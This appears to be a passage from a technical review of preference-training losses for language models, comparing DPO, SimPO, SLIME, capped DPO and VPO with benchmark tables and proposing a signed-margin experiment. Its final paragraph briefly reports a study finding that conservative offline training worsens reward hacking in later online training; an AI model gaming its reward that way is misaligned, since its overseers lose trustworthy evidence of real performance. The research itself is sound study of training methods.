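SLIME keeps a margin but protects the answers' probabilities with separate terms. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine three parts and use no reference model:

- A supervised term raises the probability of the chosen answer.
- A penalty keeps tokens in the rejected answer from becoming extremely unlikely. At their settings, it contributes about 0.004 for a token with a probability of 90%, 0.04 at 29% and 2.1 at 1%.
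- A margin term widens the lead of the chosen answer and becomes exactly zero once the lead reaches 1.5. A second, soft threshold at 1.0 reduces the push before that point.

They trained three models on UltraFeedback, starting from versions that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
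| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME did best in every row except Arena-Hard with Llama. Afanasyev and Iov attribute SimPO's collapse with Gemma to "unlearning" of good answers, but they infer this from the benchmark scores and do not report the probabilities of chosen answers. A large margin is an unlikely cause, because they set γ to only 0.2. They used fixed settings for all the models, and SimPO is sensitive to tuning.

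Removing SLIME's supervised term from the Gemma run lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, more than removing any other single part did. The score fell to 5.74 without the penalty on unlikely tokens, 5.80 without the soft threshold and 5.90 without the hard one. This fits the gradient analysis, in which a supervised term, unlike an offset, can reverse the fall in a chosen answer's probability.

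### Wide gaps and confident errors

A gap that keeps widening might also make a model too sure of its answers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 95%. Five instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many of these errors as their base models. Mistral 7B's count, for example, rose from 97 to 1,366.

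Chat formatting accounts for part of the increase, but three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models when given plain prompts. In public checkpoints of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised training, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But each stage also changed the training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the loss.

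Huang and colleagues' experiment with a capped reward gap is more informative. They replaced g in the DPO loss with the smaller of g and a ceiling, so training on a pair stops when its gap reaches the ceiling. The ceiling is at most 3.8, and it is lower when the reference model is uncertain about the first token. The table compares this version with plain DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped DPO |
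|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

Putting a ceiling on the gap made little difference after one pass, but after many passes it prevented a large increase in confident errors and preserved accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a ceiling rather than from adjusting it for uncertainty. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, plain DPO produced 153 confident errors, compared with 142 for a fixed ceiling and 138 for an adjustable one.

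There is much less evidence about SimPO's margin. Huang and colleagues tested SimPO once, with γ = 1 and one pass over 3,000 pairs. The table's last column shows the difference between the raw scores, or logits, of the two most likely first tokens. It measures certainty, not the reward gap between two answers.

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | Lead of the likeliest first token |
|---|---|---|---|
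| Starting model | 1,615 | 47.8% | 3.61 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% | 3.80 |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% | 3.92 |
| Capped DPO | 1,580 | 47.7% | 3.70 |

SimPO made the most confident errors, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its constant margin forcing probabilities apart. But SimPO's first tokens had a smaller lead than DPO's, so this mechanism doesn't explain why SimPO did worse. SimPO also has no reference model, which could account for the difference, and Huang and colleagues did not vary the margin, γ.

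Their case against γ therefore rests on a derivation. They show that SimPO keeps pushing strongly until the chosen answer's average log probability exceeds the rejected answer's by at least γ/β, and conclude that this drives the model towards certainty whether or not it knows the answer. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a wide gap between two answers doesn't require either to be likely. The chosen answer could have a probability of one in a thousand and the rejected answer one in a billion. Their theorem about DPO has the same problem, because they infer near-certain first tokens from an unlimited reward gap.

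Huang and colleagues tested DPO with different values of β. After one pass, it made 1,595 confident errors with β = 0.2, 1,630 with 0.1 and 1,701 with 0.05. A margin that shifts the loss right by a constant acts much like a lower β, so it might also increase confident errors, but they did not test this.

### Tests that changed only the margin

Of the experiments in this section, only the two SimPO sweeps varied a constant margin while keeping the rest of the loss the same. A dash in the table means the experiment gives no direct evidence on that measure.

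| Experiment | What changed | KL divergence | Probability of chosen answers | Reward gap or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, Mistral 7B | γ | – | falls as γ rises | ranking accuracy rises |
| SimPO, Pythia 1B | γ, at two learning rates | – | falls further with a larger γ at the high rate | – |
| Online training, Pythia | KL penalty or entropy bonus | grows steadily with the entropy bonus | – | – |
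| DPO-Shift | scale of the rejected reward | – | rises as the scale falls | ranking accuracy falls |
| SLIME | several terms at once | – | – | – |
| Capped DPO | ceiling on the gap | – | – | gap stops growing |

The sweeps are evidence against the idea that a constant margin is conservative. The Pythia result is the stronger evidence, because the probabilities fell far below their starting values and a larger margin made them fall further. Raising γ also widened the average reward gap in the RePO experiments, as the calculations predict.

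Neither sweep shows how γ affects KL divergence, which is what the regularization view is about. Testing that would require raising γ while holding β, the learning rate and the number of steps fixed, then measuring the divergence on each trained model's own text. Repeating the test at several learning rates would show whether a low rate had hidden the effect.

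## Should the shift change direction when new data are collected?

Offline training calls for pessimism and online training for optimism, so a developer might use a margin to shift the loss right when the data are fixed and left when the model can collect new comparisons. This rule has a good precedent in other kinds of reinforcement learning, where changing the sign of one constant switches an agent between caution and exploration.

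### Adding a constant to every reward

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that estimate the value of each action, the total reward that will follow it, and take the action with the highest estimate. A neural network produces the estimates, which start close to zero.

Adding a constant b to every reward raises the true value of every action by b/(1 − d), where the discount factor d is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. The best action stays the same, but the constant affects how tried and untried actions compare during learning. The table uses d = 0.99 and an action whose true value is 20 without the constant.

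| Constant b | Learned value of the tried action | Estimate for an untried action | Action the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | about 0 | the tried one |
| 0 | 20 | about 0 | the tried one |
| −0.5 | −30 | about 0 | the untried one |

A positive constant works like a low initial estimate, because the actions the agent has tried soon look better than the ones it hasn't. A negative constant works like a high initial estimate, since each action looks disappointing once the agent has tried it, and the agent moves on to another.

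Sun and colleagues tested positive and negative constants in both offline and online training. For offline training, they used fixed datasets from simulated walking robots and added constants to two existing methods. Positive constants improved performance and negative ones reduced it in every comparison. The best constant ranged from 1 on one dataset to 50 on another. For online training, they tried constants of −5 and 5 on a simulated humanoid. The negative constant raised final performance by 60%, while the positive one slowed learning and lowered final performance. In a set of small exploration tasks, constants between −1 and −2.5 worked well, but much larger negative constants caused too much exploration.

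The same reasoning explained why random network distillation, a well-known exploration bonus, failed with these agents. The bonus starts near 1 everywhere and shrinks as situations become familiar, so at the start of training it acts like a positive constant and discourages exploration. Subtracting a number large enough to keep the bonus below zero fixed the problem.

Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best action unchanged only if the agent's actions can't affect how long an episode lasts. A maze episode ends at the goal, so a penalty on every step also favours short routes. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, so a bonus on every step also rewards staying upright, which may explain some of the offline gains. It does not explain the humanoid result, where the positive constant hurt even though a reward for staying upright should have helped.

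### Why the precedent does not carry over

The constant cancels in a preference loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It doesn't change the best model for the RLHF objective either, since the normalizer Z cancels it.

A margin does not disappear, but a label-tied margin separates winners from losers, whereas the constant in reinforcement learning separates tried actions from untried ones. The model has data on both winners and losers.

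The closest equivalent of a positive constant would raise the probability of both answers in every pair, taking probability from answers outside the data, while the equivalent of a negative constant would lower both. A fixed offset cannot determine whether both probabilities rise or fall, because it changes only the size of a pair's gradient. If DPO is already lowering both, a right shift makes them fall faster and so moves probability to untried answers faster. The right shift then resembles the negative, exploratory constant, which is the reverse of the rule.

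A separate term can raise or lower the probability of chosen texts directly, and its sign can change with the setting.

### VPO: one term with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, built a single method, VPO, for both kinds of training. It favours rewards that promise a high value when training is online and rewards that promise a low value when training is offline. The derivation has four steps:

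1. Fit a reward r by minimizing the usual loss on the labels minus s·α·V(r). Here V(r) is the highest value that any model could reach under r after the KL penalty, α is the strength of the term, and s is +1 online and −1 offline.
2. Fix the level of the rewards, which the labels leave free. This freedom is behind the cancellation that Li and colleagues proved. VPO removes it by choosing a distribution over answers, called the calibration policy, and requiring the average reward of its answers to be zero.
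3. Rewrite V as in the derivation of XPO, but average over the calibration policy's answers. Their average reward is zero, which leaves V = −β times the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the best model for r.
4. Substitute this into the loss, with y′ standing for an answer from the calibration policy:

Online: sum of −log σ(g) + αβ · average of log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))

Offline: sum of −log σ(g) − αβ · average of log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))

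The online version pushes the model away from the calibration policy, while the offline version pulls the model towards it. The offline term is a KL penalty if the calibration policy is the reference model, and a supervised loss if it is the distribution of chosen answers. Cen and colleagues point out that XPO and SELM amount to other choices of calibration policy. Xie and colleagues describe XPO as a one-line change to online DPO, and VPO could be described the same way.

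What the term encourages depends on more than its sign. In the earlier two-answer case with β = 1, the reference model gives A and B 50% each, and a candidate model gives them 80% and 20%.

| Calibration policy | Promised value V of the candidate | Effect of the online term |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.47 | counts against the candidate |
| A and B equally often | 0.22 | counts in its favour |
| Always B | 0.92 | counts strongly in its favour |

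Online VPO can fail to explore if the calibration policy is poorly chosen. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* leaves this choice open, and *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a counterexample with three answers and a uniform reference model. The calibration policy puts more than half of its probability on the answer that the model needs to find. The online term then lowers the model's probability of giving that answer before the model has tried it. With a probability of at least 16%, VPO fails to sample the answer for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by β, whatever the value of α.

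This does not contradict VPO's own guarantee, which contains a similar factor. Cen and colleagues assume that the reward is a linear function of d features, with weights whose overall size is at most C. They prove that the total shortfall over T online rounds is at most

e^(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as in ordinary reinforcement learning with optimism. But with C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000.

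The bound in the offline guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, and its exponential factor is only e^C, or 2.7 in the same example. The guarantee requires the data to cover the best model's answers well. The bound also includes a term that depends on how well the data cover the difference between the trained model's answers and the calibration policy's, so the guarantee is weaker than one that depends only on the best model.

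The recommended strengths also differ greatly between the two theorems, because the online α includes the inverse of the large exponential factor and the offline α does not. The theory therefore does not support keeping the same magnitude and reversing the sign, even in the method designed around a change of sign.

### Evidence for the two signs

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on small simulated problems with known rewards. Online, the optimistic term slightly worsened results in the first 100 rounds and improved them later, provided that α was well chosen. Offline, the pessimistic term gave better results than a plain fit to the labels at every dataset size.

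The offline language-model experiments used science questions from ARC-Challenge, pairing each correct answer with wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped after about 1,000 steps, while pessimistic VPO's held steady on all three models. The online experiment trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize Reddit posts. Optimistic VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's during training, but its final summaries won more direct comparisons. The larger of two α values gave better results.

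A second online experiment used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three rounds of new data. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-adjusted win rates.

| Round | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | VPO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, MT-Bench | VPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO's early lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 disappeared by the third round, although exploration should help more as data accumulate. The DPO scores come from the SELM paper, so small differences could also be due to differences in set-up.

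None of the language-model experiments deliberately tested the wrong sign. Cen and colleagues tried the pessimistic term only offline and the optimistic term only online. Their results show that each term can help in its intended setting, but the pessimistic term might also have helped online. ENPO, for example, uses a supervised term to stabilize online training.

Training may also need no shift in either direction. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses a method that acts on its current estimates, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Its bounds grow at the same rate as earlier ones that relied on optimism online and pessimism offline, and in experiments the method performed about as well as more complicated ones. The proof depends on the KL penalty, which keeps some probability on every answer the reference model gives, but that probability can be tiny when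 β is small. In XPO's two-answer example, online DPO also acts on its current estimates and gets stuck, so the constants in the new online bound are presumably very large in such cases.

The better direction may also depend on how much the online task differs from the offline data. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a pool of agents offline on simulated robots, picked an optimistic and a pessimistic one, and trained each online for another 100,000 steps. The optimistic agent adapted better to a new task, but the pessimistic one did better when the task stayed close to the offline data. New data were available in both cases, so having new data did not by itself determine which agent did better.

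### Exploring with a right shift

The clearest counterexample to the rule puts an exploration bonus inside the sigmoid, where it often shifts the loss right. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) aim for a model that earns a high reward while keeping an average cost, such as harmfulness, below a limit. They argue that the separate terms in XPO and VPO don't suit this problem, because those terms assume that the best model maximizes a single objective. Here the best model balances a reward against a cost whose weight changes during training.

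Their online method, O-PD-DPO, gives every answer a bonus b(y) that is large when past comparisons cover the answer poorly. In the theory, which treats each answer as a separate item, the bonus shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The first stage of each round trains on reward labels with the loss

−log σ(g − b_w + b_l).

The pessimistic loss from Houliston and colleagues is

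−log σ(g + u_w − u_l).

The bonus b and the penalty u both measure uncertainty, but they enter with opposite signs. Wei and colleagues explain that after the bonus is subtracted, the model must assign a higher probability to a poorly covered winner to reach the same fit.

In the table, one answer has an uncertainty of 1.5 and the other 0.5. The weight is the pair's gradient weight at a gap of zero, where the weight under plain DPO is 0.50.

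| Aim | Less certain answer | Added to g | Loss curve moves | Weight | Effect on the less certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | chosen | +1 | left | 0.27 | weaker push up |
| Cautious | rejected | −1 | right | 0.73 | stronger push down |
| Exploratory | chosen | −1 | right | 0.73 | stronger push up |
| Exploratory | rejected | +1 | left | 0.27 | weaker push down |

The rule is correct only when the rejected answer is less certain. When the chosen answer is less certain, the rule gives the wrong direction for both aims.

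Online training makes the second situation common. O-PD-DPO compares each new answer from the current model with one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline's answers soon become familiar, so the new answer is usually the less certain one. If the new answer wins 70% of the time, exploration requires a right shift on 70% of the pairs. A developer who had to replace the bonus with a constant would therefore choose a right shift, although this would penalize the new answer too much in the 30% of pairs it loses.

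The direction of the shift also depends on what the labels mean. The method's second stage trains on pairs labelled by cost, where the "winner" is the costlier answer. The winner's bonus has a plus sign in this stage, so the loss shifts left when the costlier answer is less certain. This weakens the push against that answer, which again encourages exploration.

Wei and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost both approach zero as the method collects more data, however poorly the initial dataset covers good answers. This is surprising because the loss only adds an offset to existing pairs, which cannot affect an answer that appears in none of them. The proof extends the bonus to untried answers by restricting the search to models whose implied rewards, after subtracting the bonus, stay within a known range. If that range is −1 to 1 and an untried answer has a bonus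 of 3, its implied reward must be between 2 and 4, up to a constant shared by all answers, so the model has to favour it.

Wei and colleagues say that restrictions of this kind usually serve only the analysis and that developers don't enforce them in practice. Without the restriction, the bonus can still encourage a model to revisit an answer that has won only a few comparisons, but it can't directly make the model try something new. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and answers, which makes it far too loose for long text.

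### The best case for a left shift online

A constant left shift could still help online training by keeping the model's answers varied. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives A and B equally often, and 75% of annotators prefer A. If m is the constant right shift, the noisy-label formula gives these results:

| Shift | Best gap | Share of samples that are B |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 1.78 | 14% |
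| none | 1.10 | 25% |
| m = −1 | 0.76 | 32% |

The left shift gives B more than twice the share that the right shift does. If B is the better answer and the early labels were misleading by chance, sampling B more often creates more chances for new labels to correct the error.

But this exploration is undirected, because the model samples B just as often after a thousand comparisons as after four with the same result. Raising β to 1.45 with no shift would have the same effect on this pair. The left shift also keeps the model closer to its reference, so it is the more conservative choice offline. Even in its best case, then, this argument gives no reason to reverse the shift when training moves online.

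### How to test the rule

The rule is untested for language models, as there appears to be no published experiment that varies a constant margin from negative to positive in both offline and online preference training. Published searches tend to cover only one side of zero. Sun and colleagues, for instance, tried margins of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0 for the SimPO baseline in their γ-PO experiments, and the Pythia experiments used margins of zero and above. PEPO uses a left shift offline, but its developers did not compare it with a right shift.

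Two existing set-ups would make a test fairly easy to build. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and moved DPO from offline to online by changing only the number of steps between updates to the copy of the model that writes the training answers. A dash means they reported no result for that setting.

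| Steps between updates | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% |
| 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% |
| 1 (fully online) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% |

Fresh answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by nearly 30 points, far more than most margins have. Updating every 10 steps gave almost all of that gain. A test of the rule would need to compare margins within each row, because comparing rows would mostly measure the benefit of fresh data.

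The second set-up has a known standard of quality. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used one large reward model both to label the training data and to score the results, so they could measure directly how well each method optimized the preferences it was given. The reward model's scores rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores mostly fluctuated. With an 8-billion-parameter model, offline DPO beat the starting model on 70.5% of test prompts and SimPO on 71.6%, a difference within the error ranges. They ran SimPO only offline, so the experiment doesn't show how its margin behaves with new data.

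A signed sweep could combine the two:

1. **Margins.** Train DPO with the loss −log σ(g − m) for m = −2, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, keeping the reference model fixed and leaving out length normalization.
2. **Data.** Run each margin on fixed pairs from the starting model, with updates every 10 steps and with updates at every step. Use the same prompts and the same number of labels throughout.
3. **Labels.** Draw the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by the judge's scores, then repeat the test with the higher-scoring answer always winning. A margin can change the best gap in the first case but only the path of training in the second.
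4. **Regularization.** Run every margin once with β fixed and once with β adjusted to keep the regularization equal near the reference model. If β is 0.1 with no shift, it should be about 0.19 at m = 1 and 0.07 at m = −1.
5. **Measurements.** Record the judge's score, the KL divergence on the model's own text, the variety of its new answers, and the share of hard problems that it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

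With three runs per setting, the sweep would take 126 runs for each kind of label, so it would be practical to start with a small model. The rule predicts that the best margin is positive with fixed pairs and negative with new pairs. The rule would be wrong if the best margin had the same sign in both settings. If the differences disappeared after adjusting β, the margin would have changed only the strength of regularization.

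The same runs could include the offsets u_w − u_l and u_l − u_w, where u is an answer's uncertainty, measured by disagreement between several reward models. According to the four-row table, the first should do better offline and the second online. A control that shuffles the uncertainties among the answers would keep the mix of left and right shifts, but would test whether it matters which answers are uncertain.

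A final stage could test whether an offline margin affects later exploration. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses a similar design but varies β instead of the margin. It trains one model offline at each of three β values, measures how varied each model's output is, and then continues training each one online. It concludes that conservative offline training makes reward hacking worse in the online stage. Repeating this with negative and positive margins, followed by identical online training with m = 0, would separate the lasting effects of the offline shift from those of a shift applied while new data arrive. Testing on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts would also show whether the best direction depends on how new the task is, as it did for the simulated robots.
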